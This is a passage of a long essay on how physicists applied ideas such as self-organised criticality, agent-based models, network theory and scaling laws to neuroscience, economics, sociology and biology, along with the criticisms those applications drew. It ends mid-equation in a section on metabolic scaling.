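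Researchers who study the Sun and hot ionised gases were more receptive. They already had observations of solar flares and other sudden releases of energy on many scales, and they used the idea of avalanches to organise them, though often more loosely than Bak had defined it.

### Sand, rice and lentils

Heinrich Jaeger, Chu-heng Liu and Sidney Nagel tested the model against real sandpiles at the University of Chicago and reported in 1989 that the avalanches did not follow a power law. Dry grains need a steeper slope to start sliding than to keep sliding. A pile therefore tends to build up to the steeper angle, release one large slide and build up again, so the large slides have a typical size.

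Bak's group had said in 1988 that they were not interested in sandpiles themselves, and Watkins and colleagues also think it unfair to expect real sand to obey the model. I mostly agree that the model's name doesn't commit it to describing real sand, but the result still counted against the theory.

 If the details of a system do not matter, the momentum of sand grains should not have mattered either.

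In 1996 Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and several colleagues tested the theory on piles of rice. Piles of long grains had avalanches of all sizes, as the theory requires, but piles of rounder grains did not. The researchers concluded that self-organised criticality is not as "universal" as Bak's group had supposed, and that it depends on how the moving grains lose energy. Long grains tend to slide and soon stop, while rounder ones roll and keep their momentum.

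Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening and self-organized criticality* (Aegerter, Günther and Wijngaarden, 2003) reports power-law avalanches on a three-dimensional rice pile, with an exponent of about 1.2. *Relation between self-organized criticality and grain aspect ratio in granular piles* compares rice, lentils, quinoa and mung beans. Three of the four at first seemed to have power-law avalanches, but closer checks confirmed them only for rice. Self-organised criticality therefore occurs in at least one kind of pile, and experimenters have to test which materials produce it.

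### Avalanches in the brain

In 2003 the neuroscientists John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded electrical activity in slices of rat cortex with grids of 60 electrodes. They divided the recordings into windows of a few milliseconds and counted each unbroken run of active windows as one avalanche. The number of electrodes active in an avalanche followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. Theory predicts that exponent when each event triggers one other on average, and they measured an average close to one.

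Two separate measurements agreed, which made this better evidence than a straight line alone. But with 60 electrodes, the line covered less than two powers of ten. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (2025) cites later work by Plenz and other researchers that reported similar avalanches in awake monkeys, resting people and sleepers.

There is also a plausible reason for a brain to stay near a critical point. Activity dies out if each signal triggers too few others, and runs out of control, as in a seizure, if each triggers too many. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes the hypothesis that a brain between these extremes avoids both problems and responds quickly to the outside world. In 2011 Plenz and colleagues used drugs to shift the balance between excitation and inhibition in cortical tissue, and found that the tissue could carry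 the most information near the balance at which avalanches appear. Experiments like this are more informative than another histogram because they change the supposed cause and measure an effect.

The main objection is that power laws can arise in a brain that is not critical. In 2017, Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed that even units that do not influence one another can produce them if they share an input whose strength varies. Strong input makes many units fire and produces long bursts, while weak input produces short ones. A mixture of long and short bursts can look like a power law even though no burst spreads from unit to unit.

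Neuronal avalanches are well established, but researchers still disagree about whether the brain is critical, and avalanche sizes alone are not enough to settle the question. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026) offers an explanation of those sizes that does not require criticality. *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (2026) favours the hypothesis and cites 2025 work by Mauro Copelli and others that links scaling in the mouse cortex to better performance.

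### Physicists and economists in Santa Fe

Senior scientists, many of them from Los Alamos, founded the Santa Fe Institute in 1984 for interdisciplinary research. The physicists Philip Anderson and David Pines and the economist Kenneth Arrow organised the institute's economics meeting in September 1987. Arrow invited ten economists, and Anderson invited ten physicists, biologists and computer scientists. Economists were thus involved from the start, whereas Bak's group had written for other physicists.

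The economists presented rational expectations and the efficient-market hypothesis, which were then at the height of their influence. The first holds that people make no systematic mistakes when they forecast the economy, and the second that prices already reflect all available information. According to Bouchaud, Anderson responded, "Do you guys really believe that?"

The economist Brian Arthur, who led the institute's first economics programme, wanted to replace the perfectly rational people in economic models with people who guess, learn and change their minds. His best-known example is about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe.

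### The El Farol problem

A hundred people each decide whether to go to the bar on Thursday. They enjoy it if fewer than 60 people come, and otherwise would rather stay at home. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in earlier weeks. A forecast that everyone shares can't be right, because they all go if they expect 40 people and all stay at home if they expect 80.

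Arthur's answer, published in 1994, was to give people different rules of thumb. Suppose attendance in the last four weeks was 72, 48, 70 and 38, and people use the following four rules:

| Rule | People using it | Forecast | Decision | Forecast a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | 38 | Go | 55 |
| Average of the last four weeks | 20 | 57 | Go | 53 |
| Same as two weeks ago | 30 | 70 | Stay | 38 |
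| 100 minus last week | 15 | 62 | Stay | 45 |

This week 55 people go and have a good time. The four-week average was the most accurate rule, so some people may switch to it. But a week later all four rules forecast fewer than 60, so all 100 people go and every forecast is badly wrong.

Four rules are too few to keep the crowd divided. Arthur gave each simulated person several rules from a much larger pool, and each person followed whichever of their own had recently done best. Attendance still fluctuated, but it averaged about 60. If it stayed above 60 for long, people would abandon the rules that forecast a quiet evening, and fewer would go. No rule stayed successful for long, because its success depended on which rules everyone else was using.

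El Farol works very well as a metaphor, since it shows how a group can reach a sensible average even though its members never agree on a forecast. It is weaker as evidence about how people think, because attendance would also average 60, usually within about five people either way, if everyone ignored the past and went to the bar with a probability of 60 per cent. Physicists later simplified El Farol into the minority game, the model market that Shalizi criticised.

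### An artificial stock market

Arthur then built a simulated stock market with the computer scientist John Holland, the physicist Richard Palmer, the economist Blake LeBaron and Paul Tayler. Its 25 traders could hold a safe bond or a share that paid an unpredictable dividend. Each trader had 100 rules for forecasting the share price, such as one that applied only when the price was above its recent average. From time to time the program discarded a trader's worst rules and made new ones by combining and randomly altering the better ones.

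The result depended on how often the traders revised their rules. When they revised them about once every 1,000 periods, the price stayed close to the value that rational-expectations theory gives. When they revised them every 250 periods, the market had bubbles and crashes, and volatility came in clusters, as it does in real markets. Traders also began to use rules based on past price patterns, which are useless if everyone is rational but can be profitable if enough others follow them.

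The result was appealing because the standard theory appeared as a special case of a more general one. But nobody knew how many periods of the simulation corresponded to a day or a year of real trading, so they couldn't tell which version resembled Wall Street. In 2002 the economist Norman Ehrentreich found that the routine for randomly altering the rules was biased towards producing rules that used market information, including price patterns. Some of the apparent learning was therefore a product of this bias.

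### Too many settings

Ehrentreich's finding illustrates the main objection to agent-based models in economics. A modeller has to decide how firms set prices, how households save, how banks lend and how quickly they all learn, and often has little evidence for any of these choices. A model with ten settings, each with five plausible values, has almost ten million versions. Some of them will probably reproduce past growth and recessions even if their mechanisms are wrong.

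The data can't rule out many of these versions, either. Seventy-five years of quarterly figures provide only 300 data points and perhaps a dozen recessions. Matching a few stylised facts about the economy is therefore a weak test, and modellers now put considerable effort into better ones. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026), for example, examines how sensitive a well-known simulated economy is to its settings.

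Modellers can reply by forecasting. A model that fits past data only because its builders tuned it should do badly on data that did not exist when they built it.

### The lockdown forecast

*Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020) forecast how far the UK's GDP in the second quarter of 2020 would fall below its level at the end of 2019. A group based mainly at Oxford published it on 21 May, about two months into the country's first lockdown. One member was Doyne Farmer, a physicist with long ties to the Santa Fe Institute who had argued in *Nature* in 2009 that economics needed agent-based models.

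| Forecast or estimate | Fall in UK output |
|---|---|
| Oxford group, May 2020 | 21.5% |
| Median of institutions and financial firms, May 2020 | 16.6% |
| Bank of England, May 2020 | 30% |
| First official estimate, August 2020 | 22.1% |
| Revised official estimate, September 2020 | 21.8% |

The UK's statistics office, the ONS, published the first official figure and revised it in ONS (2020). The Bank of England called its figure an illustrative scenario, so comparing it with the others is a little harsh. Even so, the Oxford forecast was very close.

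*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which divides the economy into 55 industries and advances one day at a time. Each industry orders supplies, uses up its stocks, hires or dismisses workers, and produces as much as its workers and supplies allow. The model represents the lockdown as a sudden loss of workers and customers, after which shortages spread from one industry to another.

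The hardest choice was how to model an industry that runs short of an input. The steel industry, for example, buys from restaurants, presumably for canteens and for entertaining clients. One standard model assumes that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, which implies that closing restaurants would stop steel production. Another lets firms substitute inputs so freely that a steelmaker could replace iron with restaurant meals. The group instead asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without for two months, and let only shortages of those inputs limit production.

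Afterwards, Pichler and colleagues asked how much of their success was luck. They ran the model with all 30 combinations of six versions of the initial shock and five assumptions about supplies. In 28 of these, the average error for total output was between about −10 and +10 percentage points. The other two predicted a fall about 30 points too large. The original forecast was among the best, but a corrected version with the same basic assumptions did slightly worse on total output. For individual industries, the original forecast was wrong by about 14 points on average. The model did particularly badly on car manufacturing and air travel.

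They chose not to search for the best-fitting settings, because fitting the model to a single lockdown would have taught them little. This makes the forecast more credible, but it is still a single success, and other reasonable settings could have missed by a wide margin. The model had one representative firm per industry and one representative household, so it was not agent-based in the strict sense. The result supports using simple rules to simulate an economy that is out of balance, which is part of what Arthur and Farmer had argued for, but it is little evidence of whether simulating millions of different people improves a forecast.

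### Agent-based models at central banks

Sebastian Poledna and colleagues provided a more direct test with a model of the Austrian economy that simulated households, firms, banks and a government. They took most of its settings from national accounts and other official statistics, which left far fewer to adjust. According to *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), the model's short-term forecasts were competitive with those of two standard kinds of model, vector autoregressions and DSGE models. Vector autoregressions extrapolate from past relations between variables such as output and inflation. DSGE models calculate how households and firms would behave if they planned ahead and markets balanced.

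Being competitive with DSGE models is a modest achievement, however. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) cites evidence that DSGE models forecast no better than simple statistical benchmarks beyond one quarter ahead. Agent-based models can do more than reproduce the past, but they have not yet shown a large and consistent advantage.

Central banks use agent-based models, mostly alongside standard models. DSGE models remain their usual forecasting tool. The Bank of Canada has an agent-based model called CANVAS, and researchers at the Bank of Italy helped write BeforeIT.jl, free software that runs Poledna's model. In 2016 the Bank of England published an agent-based model of the housing market, which Farmer helped to build, and used it to study a limit on mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. In the simulation, the limit reduced the swings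 in house prices. A model with one average household could not have studied this well, because the limit affects only the people who want to borrow the most.

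## Physicists in the study of social networks and opinion

When physicists took up social networks in 1998, sociologists had been studying them for more than sixty years. Sociologists did not help to bring the physicists in, whereas economists had helped to organise the Santa Fe meeting at which physicists took up economics. A network consists of nodes, such as people, and links between them, such as friendships. A node's degree is the number of links it has.

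### What sociologists already had

In the early 1930s, an unusual number of girls ran away from a school in Hudson, New York. The psychiatrist Jacob Moreno and his collaborator Helen Jennings mapped the girls' feelings towards one another as a network, and Moreno argued that a girl's place in it explained whether she ran away better than her personality did. He imagined this work as a kind of physics, with "social atoms" and laws of "social gravitation" (Borgatti et al., 2009).

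Later researchers worked out how to measure a person's place in such a map. At MIT in the late 1940s, Alex Bavelas and his students controlled who could communicate with whom in small groups, and studied the effect on productivity and morale. They needed a number for how central each person was, and over the next thirty years other researchers proposed many more. The sociologist Linton Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, reduced them to three ideas:

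- Degree is the number of people someone has a direct link to.
- Closeness depends on how few steps it takes to reach everyone else.
- Betweenness depends on how many of the shortest paths between other people pass through that person.

A network of nine people might consist of two groups of four friends, in which everyone knows everyone else in their group, and Ann, who knows one member of each group. Ann has the lowest degree, 2, but the highest betweenness, because all 16 shortest paths between the groups pass through her. If she moves away, the groups lose touch. Leo Katz and Phillip Bonacich developed a fourth measure, which gives more weight to links with well-connected people. Google's original method of ranking web pages used a closely related calculation.

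Sociologists also had models of the "small world", the common experience of finding that a stranger knows someone you know. Ithiel de Sola Pool and Manfred Kochen estimated how long the chains of acquaintances between people should be. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people to pass a letter to a distant stranger through acquaintances. Most letters never arrived, but those that did took about six steps.

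Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, studied citations between scientific papers as a network. In 1976 he published a model of why a few papers receive so many citations.

### Rewiring a ring

Duncan Watts, who had just finished a doctorate in applied mechanics, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz published their small-world model in *Nature* in 1998. They wanted to explain why short chains of acquaintances connect strangers even though people's friends tend to know one another. That overlap should make strangers hard to reach, because many of your friends' friends are people you already know.

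Their model starts with people in a ring, each linked to the nearest few. Suppose there are 1,000 people and each knows the nearest ten, five on either side. Two thirds of the possible pairs among anyone's ten acquaintances then know each other, a proportion called clustering. Getting from one person to another takes about 50 steps on average.

Each link then has a probability p of having one end moved to a person chosen at random. If p is 1 per cent, about 50 of the 5,000 links move. Clustering falls by only about 3 per cent, but the average distance drops to roughly ten steps, because each shortcut also shortens paths for the neighbours of the two people it joins. If p is 100 per cent, the average distance is about three steps, but almost none of anyone's acquaintances know each other.

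Watts and Strogatz found the same combination of short paths and high clustering among film actors who had appeared together, in the power grid of the western United States and in the nervous system of a worm. Real friendships aren't arranged in a ring, so the model is metaphorical, but it shows that a very small amount of randomness is enough to create short paths in a clustered network. Schweitzer (2018), in *Sociophysics*, counts the model among the useful contributions from physics because it gave social scientists an explicit mechanism that they could connect to properties they had already discussed.

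### Growth and the exponent 3

The physicist Albert-László Barabási and his group mapped part of the World Wide Web and found that a few pages, such as Yahoo's home page, had far more links than the rest. If links were placed at random, nearly every page would have close to the average number. The distribution of links per page looked like a power law, and the group called networks with this pattern scale-free.

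Barabási and his student Réka Albert proposed an explanation in *Science* in 1999. In their model, a network grows, and each new node is more likely to link to a node that already has many links, a rule called preferential attachment. The exponent can be derived from these two assumptions in a few steps.

- Each new node brings m links, and each link goes to an existing node with a probability proportional to that node's degree.
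- After t nodes have joined, the network has about mt links. Each link has two ends, so all the degrees add up to 2mt.
- A node of degree k therefore gains m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) links on average when the next node joins. Growth at that rate makes k proportional to √t.
- A node starts with m links, so one that joined at step s has k = m√(t/s).
- Its degree is greater than k only if it joined before step t × m²/k². Those nodes make up a fraction m²/k² of the total.

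The share of nodes with more than k links thus falls as 1/k², and the share with exactly k links falls as 1/k³, whatever the value of m.

The derivation also implies that the best-connected nodes should be the oldest. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) recounts how researchers soon compared the age of websites with their degree and found that the best-connected sites were not necessarily the oldest. Google, for example, was a young site when it overtook older ones. Physicists then added a "fitness" to each node, so that a fit newcomer could catch up. They also let links and nodes disappear, which changes the exponent. These changes made the theory more realistic but much harder to refute.

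### What Price had derived

In Price's model a new paper cites m earlier papers on average, and it chooses each with a probability proportional to the citations that paper has already received, plus one. Without the extra one, a paper with no citations could never get its first. After t papers these weights add up to (m + 1)t, and the same steps as before give an exponent of

2 + 1/m.

If papers cite ten others on average, the exponent is 2.1. Price called the process cumulative advantage.

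Both models are special cases of a general rule that Wang (2026) uses in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*. Under this rule, a node's chance of gaining a link is proportional to its degree plus a constant δ, which gives an exponent of 3 + δ/m. Barabási and Albert's model has δ = 0. In Price's model, δ is 1 − m if a paper's own m references count towards its degree, so the exponent is again 2 + 1/m.

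The idea also predates Price. César Hidalgo's review *Disconnected, Fragmented, or United?* traces it to John Willis and Udny Yule in 1922, with rediscoveries by Herbert Simon in 1955 and the sociologist Robert Merton in 1968. Barabási and Albert's new step was to apply it to many kinds of networks and to claim that it explained most of them.

### Two groups that did not cite each other

Freeman's *Going the Wrong Way on a One-Way Street* maps the citations between articles on small worlds published up to 2003. The physicists' articles form one cluster and the social network researchers' articles another, with few citations between the two. In the five years after Watts and Strogatz's paper, physicists published more on the subject than social network researchers had in 45 years.

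Watts and Strogatz cited none of the earlier formal models, though Pool and Kochen's and one by Harrison White were in print. In a 1999 paper in *Physica A*, Barabási, Albert and Hawoong Jeong analysed what sociologists called degree centrality, but did not mention centrality or Price. Economists later complained that econophysicists also neglected earlier work and used weak statistics.

Freeman names three physicists, Price, White and Peter Killworth, who instead read the literature on social networks, joined the people working on it and added to their research. White helped invent a method that groups people by the pattern of their ties, so two people can hold the same position without knowing each other. Killworth worked with the anthropologist Russell Bernard and others on the accuracy of small-world chains.

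Mark Newman carried ideas the other way, from sociology into physics. He read a standard textbook on social network analysis, saw that betweenness could be useful, and applied it to collaborations among scientists in a 2001 paper in *Physical Review E*, citing Freeman's original derivation. Two years earlier, Watts had told sociologists that betweenness would probably take too much computing on large networks. Other physicists began using betweenness within a year of Newman's paper, and biologists followed.

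Many sociologists were annoyed by the physicists' arrival. Bonacich titled a 2004 piece in the journal *Social Networks* "The Invasion of the Physicists". In *Isolated social networkers*, Eszter Hargittai (2005) complained about a physics preprint on voting in the Eurovision Song Contest because a fellow blogger, the sociologist Kieran Healy, had reported similar findings more than a year earlier.

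In *Networks and Netwars*, Shalizi (2005) largely agreed. He argued that physicists referee one another's papers on a subject none of them has studied, so nobody catches the repetition. But he credited them with comparing social networks with biological and technical ones, studying how things spread across a network, and improving methods for finding communities within it. He advised them to send papers on social science to social science journals, just as the physicists who helped create molecular biology had published in biology journals. Freeman urged his colleagues to welcome the physicists, although they had at first ignored his measures.

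### Are most networks scale-free?

Barabási wrote in his popular book *Linked* (2002) that "amazingly simple and far-reaching natural laws" govern the networks around us. He claimed that most complex networks follow a power law with an exponent usually between 2 and 3. The evidence was often a line on a log-log plot. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) quotes the network scientist Petter Holme, who remembered squinting at the screen from an angle to judge whether a curve was straight.

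Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the claim on 928 networks from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. They used the method that Clauset had developed with Shalizi and Newman, and ignored all nodes below a minimum degree, chosen so that a power law fitted the rest as well as possible. They fitted the alternative distributions to the same nodes, which gave the power law a slight advantage.

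Many networks have more than one degree distribution. A citation network, for example, has one for citations received, one for references given and one for the two combined. Broido and Clauset therefore graded each network by how many of its distributions passed.

| Grade | Main requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | As for "strong", in nearly every distribution | 4% |
| Strong | As for "weak", with an exponent between 2 and 3 and no rival that fits better | 10% |
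| Weak | As for "weakest", with at least 50 nodes in the fitted range | 19% |
| Weakest | The test does not reject a power law in at least half the distributions | 29% |
| Super-weak | No rival fits better in at least half, even if the power law fits badly | 46% |
| Not scale-free | Meets none of these | 49% |

The grades overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The log-normal distribution fitted better than the power law in 48 per cent of networks and worse in only 12 per cent, and neither fitted clearly better in the rest. More than a quarter of the networks were maps of fungi and slime moulds, which grow across a surface and were unlikely to be scale-free. Excluding them raises the share of networks in the top grade only from 4 to 5 per cent. No social network reached either of the top two grades.

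### The replies

Barabási answered Broido and Clauset's 2018 preprint, which had slightly different figures, in *Love is all you need*. He pointed out that when they tested their method on artificial networks grown by preferential attachment, none reached the top grade.

It was a good point, because in a directed network the rule shapes only the links that a node receives. A network can therefore follow the theory perfectly and still have a distribution that fails. In the published version, Broido and Clauset also tried counting a network if any one of its distributions passed. The artificial networks then reached the top grade, as they should, and so did 18 per cent of the real ones, over four times as many as before but still far from a majority.

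Barabási argued more broadly that no real network should follow a pure power law, because ageing, deleted links and differences in fitness all alter the distribution of links. He thought researchers should therefore work out the right curve for each network before testing it. Otherwise, in his view, they are like someone who drops a rock and a feather and concludes that gravity is wrong. He noted that the preprint's tests favoured a power law with an exponential cut-off for about half the networks, and that his theory predicts this curve for many networks. But the curve includes the pure power law as a special case, so it can never fit worse, and processes other than those in his theory could also produce it.

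Clauset replied in Quanta that anyone who watched 1,000 objects fall would soon see the effects of both gravity and air resistance, but that no such common pattern had appeared in nearly 1,000 networks. Strogatz agreed that no single effect seemed to dominate. Watts objected that supporters who now required only heavy tails were "really shifting the goal posts".

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, offered a more careful defence. They defined a power law by its behaviour at very high degrees, and allowed the distribution any shape below a fixed degree, however large. In their collection of 115 networks, 49 per cent of the undirected ones met this definition. But they accepted any exponent below 5, a limit they called arbitrary, whereas the original claim was about exponents from 2 to 3. They explained that no statistical test can decide whether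 a finite set of degrees comes from such a distribution. Their definition may be right for mathematicians, but it means that no data could refute the claim that most networks are scale-free.

Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, tested the idea that limited size hides a power law. If it does, smaller samples of the same network should depart from the power law in a predictable way. They took random samples of a quarter, half and three quarters of the nodes in about 200 networks, and checked whether the distributions of links per node coincided after rescaling. Many networks of proteins, computers and web pages passed, but transport, infrastructure and social networks often failed. The two sides agree fairly well that power laws fit worst in the networks sociologists study.

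The results still depend on the method. *Beyond the Power Law* (2023) reports that more of Broido and Clauset's distributions pass under other tests of fit. Wang refitted 3,440 of these distributions in 2026. Many nodes have exactly the minimum degree, and changing how many of those nodes were included moved the exponent from one side of 3 to the other in about a tenth of cases. For one network of collaborating physicists, the exponent was about 4 or about 7, depending on how much of the data the search considered.

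### Voters who do not vote

Physicists began modelling opinions before they began modelling networks. The Ising model's up and down arrows can stand for yes and no, and a magnet can stand for a society that agrees. In the even simpler voter model, which mathematicians introduced in the 1970s, a randomly chosen person copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour at each step.

Suppose everyone can meet everyone else and a fraction x say yes. The number of yeses rises by one when a person who says no copies one who says yes, which has a probability of about x(1 − x). It falls by one when the reverse happens, which has the same probability. The number is therefore as likely to rise as to fall, and it stops changing only when everyone agrees. If 60 people out of 100 start with yes, the group has a 60 per cent chance of ending up unanimous for yes.

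Unanimity takes a long time in a large group. If 60 per cent of people start with the same opinion, it takes about 0.67 × N rounds on average, where N is the number of people and each person copies someone once per round on average. A group of 100 needs about 67 rounds. A city of a million people who each copied someone once a day would need more than 1,800 years.

These predictions are clear, but no electorate drifts towards unanimity in this way, and people have reasons for their opinions. Schweitzer, himself a physicist, objects that the voters in these models only copy others instead of voting. He writes that the models "gratified the sociophysicist, but they did not impress the sociologist", because they revealed a lot about statistical physics but little about society.

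Later voter models can do better, and one from 2014 was compared with US election results. Juan Fernández-Gracia and colleagues placed simulated voters in US counties, let them copy people where they lived and where they worked, and added random changes of mind. The model reproduced how much vote shares vary between counties and how the similarity between counties fades with distance. However, the researchers had to choose the amount of randomness to fit the data, and other mechanisms might give the same pattern.

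Schweitzer thinks physicists did their best work when they started from an existing social theory. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1997 that people are more likely to interact if they already have something in common, and become more alike when they do. In his simulation, each person has a list of traits, such as a religion and a cuisine, and may copy one from a neighbour. People usually end up in several regions with different cultures, because neighbours who share nothing stop interacting. Physicists then found that a small rate of random changes in people's traits can destroy this diversity, since a chance similarity lets two regions start to merge. Axelrod's conclusion therefore depended on the assumption that traits never change at random.

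### What other fields took up

Biologists had large new maps of genes and proteins but few tools for analysing them. Only a few amino acids in a protein are critical to how it folds. In 2002 four biophysicists treated amino acids that lie close together as linked, and found that those with high betweenness tended to be the critical ones. Others later argued that closeness identifies them better. Jeong, Barabási and colleagues reported in 2001 that removing a protein with many links was more likely to kill a yeast cell than removing one with few, but later studies found gaps in the data that cast doubt on the result.

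Newman and Michelle Girvan applied betweenness to links instead of nodes. A link between two communities carries many shortest paths, so their method removes the link with the highest betweenness, recalculates, and repeats until the communities separate. They tested it on a karate club that the anthropologist Wayne Zachary had watched split in two after a quarrel, and it placed all but one of the 34 members on the correct side. Freeman mentions this work as an example of physicists improving the sociologists' tools.

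Epidemiologists already knew that a few people with many contacts can sustain an epidemic. Physicists worked out what this implies for whole networks. In their simplest approximation, a disease can spread widely only if its rate of transmission along a link, divided by the rate of recovery, exceeds

(average degree) / (average of the squared degree).

If everyone has four contacts, this threshold is 4/16 = 0.25. If instead 99 per cent of people have three contacts and 1 per cent have 103, the average is still four, but the average square is 115, so the threshold falls to about 0.035. For a power law with an exponent of 3 or less, the average square grows without limit as the network grows, and in 2001 Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani concluded that such networks have no threshold.

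Holme (2019) points out in *Rare and everywhere* that this holds only for infinite networks. In a real population the threshold may be very low, but it isn't zero. The practical lesson doesn't depend on a power law either, since the example with 103 contacts has none. Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can be useful for this purpose even when real degrees are only heavy-tailed.

The same arithmetic can help target scarce vaccine when nobody knows who the hubs are. In 2003, Reuven Cohen and colleagues proposed picking people at random, asking each to name a contact, and vaccinating the contact. In the example, a randomly chosen contact has about a 26 per cent chance of being a hub, compared with 1 per cent for a randomly chosen person.

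Schweitzer's own example of success in epidemiology relies on measured data instead of a universal law. In 2004 Lars Hufnagel, Dirk Brockmann and Theo Geisel combined a standard model of infection with passenger traffic between the world's 500 largest airports, and simulated the SARS outbreak of 2003. The simulated spread agreed well with the cases countries reported. They made the comparison after the outbreak, so it was not a forecast, but they could use the model to compare ways of containing future outbreaks.

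## Scaling laws for bodies and cities

In the mid-1990s the physicist Geoffrey West, of Los Alamos and later the Santa Fe Institute, joined two ecologists at the University of New Mexico, James Brown and Brian Enquist, to explain why large animals use less energy per kilogram than small ones. West worked with specialists from the start, unlike most of the physicists who took up social networks. The three published their theory in 1997. Ten years later West and other colleagues reported similar laws for cities.

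### Kleiber's law

An animal's metabolic rate is the energy it uses per second, which biologists usually measure at rest. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Max Rubner argued that metabolic rate should grow as mass to the power 2/3, because animals lose heat through their skin and a body's surface area grows as the 2/3 power of its volume (Ribeiro and Pereira 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Scaling Laws in Biological Systems*). In 1932 the agricultural biologist Max Kleiber found an exponent closer to 3/4. He based it on 13 measurements, according to Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*.

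The two exponents are hard to tell apart. If one animal is twice as heavy as another, it uses 2^(3/4) = 1.68 times as much energy under Kleiber's law and 2^(2/3) = 1.59 times as much under Rubner's, a difference of 6 per cent. The gap widens over a larger range of masses, but even between a shrew and a whale, which is about a hundred million times heavier, the two predictions differ by less than a factor of five. Mammals of the same mass can differ in energy use by a factor of about ten, according to Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008), in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*. Averaging over hundreds of species removes much of this scatter, but most of the mammals that biologists have measured are small, so a few very large ones strongly affect the estimated exponent.

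Biologists cared about the answer because other quantities also seemed to follow quarter powers. Heart rate falls roughly as mass to the power 1/4, and lifespan rises at about the same rate. If one mammal is 10,000 times heavier than another, its heart beats about a tenth as fast and it lives about ten times as long. Simple geometry gives exponents in thirds, and nobody had a general explanation for quarters.

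### A network of tubes

West, Brown and Enquist looked for the explanation in the network that carries blood from the heart to the capillaries, the smallest vessels. Suppose that every vessel splits into two. (Other numbers give the same exponent.)

- Capillaries are the same size in every species, and each delivers the same amount of oxygen per second. Metabolic rate is therefore proportional to the number of capillaries.
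- The network has to fill the body, so the vessels at each level must together serve the same total volume. Each vessel serves a volume proportional to the cube of its length. The number of vessels doubles at each split, so the cube of the length must halve, which makes a vessel 2^(1/3) = 1.26 times as long as each of its branches.
- Natural selection has minimised the energy that the heart spends on pumping. In large vessels, this means that the pulse should not reflect back from the junctions. Two branches must then have the same total cross-section as the vessel they come from, so that vessel has twice the cross-section of each branch.
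- A vessel therefore holds 2 × 1.26 = 2.52 times as much blood as each of its branches.

Adding one more level at the heart end gives a larger animal with twice as many capillaries, and so twice the metabolic rate. The new aorta holds 2.52 times as much blood as the old one, and in a large network the total volume of blood grows by almost the same factor. Minimizing energy loss also makes body mass proportional to blood volume in the model, so an animal 2.52 times as heavy uses twice as much energy. Since 2.52 is 2^(4/3), metabolic rate grows as mass to the power 3/4.

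A larger body has longer blood vessels to fill, so it needs more blood for each capillary. The 3 in 3/4 comes from the three dimensions of space, and the same argument in two dimensions would give 2/3.

In small vessels, however, friction is the main source of energy loss, and the best design increases the total cross-section by 26 per cent at each split. This also slows the blood, which is necessary for oxygen to leave it. A small vessel holds only twice as much blood as each of its branches, and a network made entirely of such vessels would have an exponent close to 1. The three argued that every mammal has the same number of small-vessel levels, so the large vessels mostly determine the exponent in a big enough animal.

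The theory also predicted quantities it was not built to explain. It implied, for example, that the radii of the aorta and the windpipe should both grow as body mass to the power 0.375, and the measured exponents were 0.36 for the aorta and 0.39 for the windpipe. Most of the measurements it was compared with were already in textbooks, which makes them weaker tests than new ones would have been. In 1997 there were no data on how the number of capillaries grows with body mass, although the whole derivation depends on it.

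### The critics and the replies

Some critics attacked the mathematics. *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* calls the idea "appealing and elegant" but shows that, contrary to the 1997 theory, minimizing energy loss does not force vessels to split into the same number of branches at every level. In *Demystifying the West, Brown & Enquist model of the allometry of metabolism*, the ecologists Etienne, Apol and Olff also found the model appealing but reported that biologists had not generally accepted it.

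Others proposed different causes. One group treated metabolism as the sum of many processes, each with its own exponent. West, Savage and colleagues replied in *Red Herrings and Rotten Fish* that this model covered only mammals and did not explain why so many other organisms and traits follow quarter powers. The complaint about scope was fair, but it was not evidence that blood vessels are the cause. The argument became rather heated. *Heterogeneity of cells may explain allometric scaling of metabolic rate* (2015) offers another explanation. It cites a critique titled as a question about whether the network model is "mathematically correct and biologically relevant", and a 2005 reply, with a title beginning "Yes", by Brown, West and Enquist.

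The most damaging test of the model came from Van Savage, one of West's own collaborators, working with Deeds and Fontana. They set out its eight assumptions and agreed that the 1997 claim about branching was wrong. They also pointed out that the model gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal. In the model, a shrew has only about 25 levels of vessels, nearly all of the small kind.

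Savage and colleagues built artificial networks of vessels that covered the range from shrew to whale and fitted a straight line to them, as biologists do with real animals. The exponent was 0.81, outside the margin of error of every estimate for mammals they considered. They tried moving the point where large vessels give way to small ones, making that transition gradual, and letting small vessels split into three, four or five. The last change lowered the exponent, but never to 3/4.

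The model also implies that the slope should be steepest among small mammals and fall towards 3/4 among large ones, but in data on 626 species, Savage and colleagues found that the slope tended to rise with mass. A network made only of the large kind of vessel would produce a slope that rises with mass, but the blood would reach the capillaries as fast as it left the heart. They concluded that the model needed changes, but still defended the general idea that supply networks govern metabolism.

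Painter had already found a rising slope in two collections of 391 and 619 species. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues described it by adding a squared term to the straight line:

log B = β₀ + β₁ log M + β₂ (log M)²,

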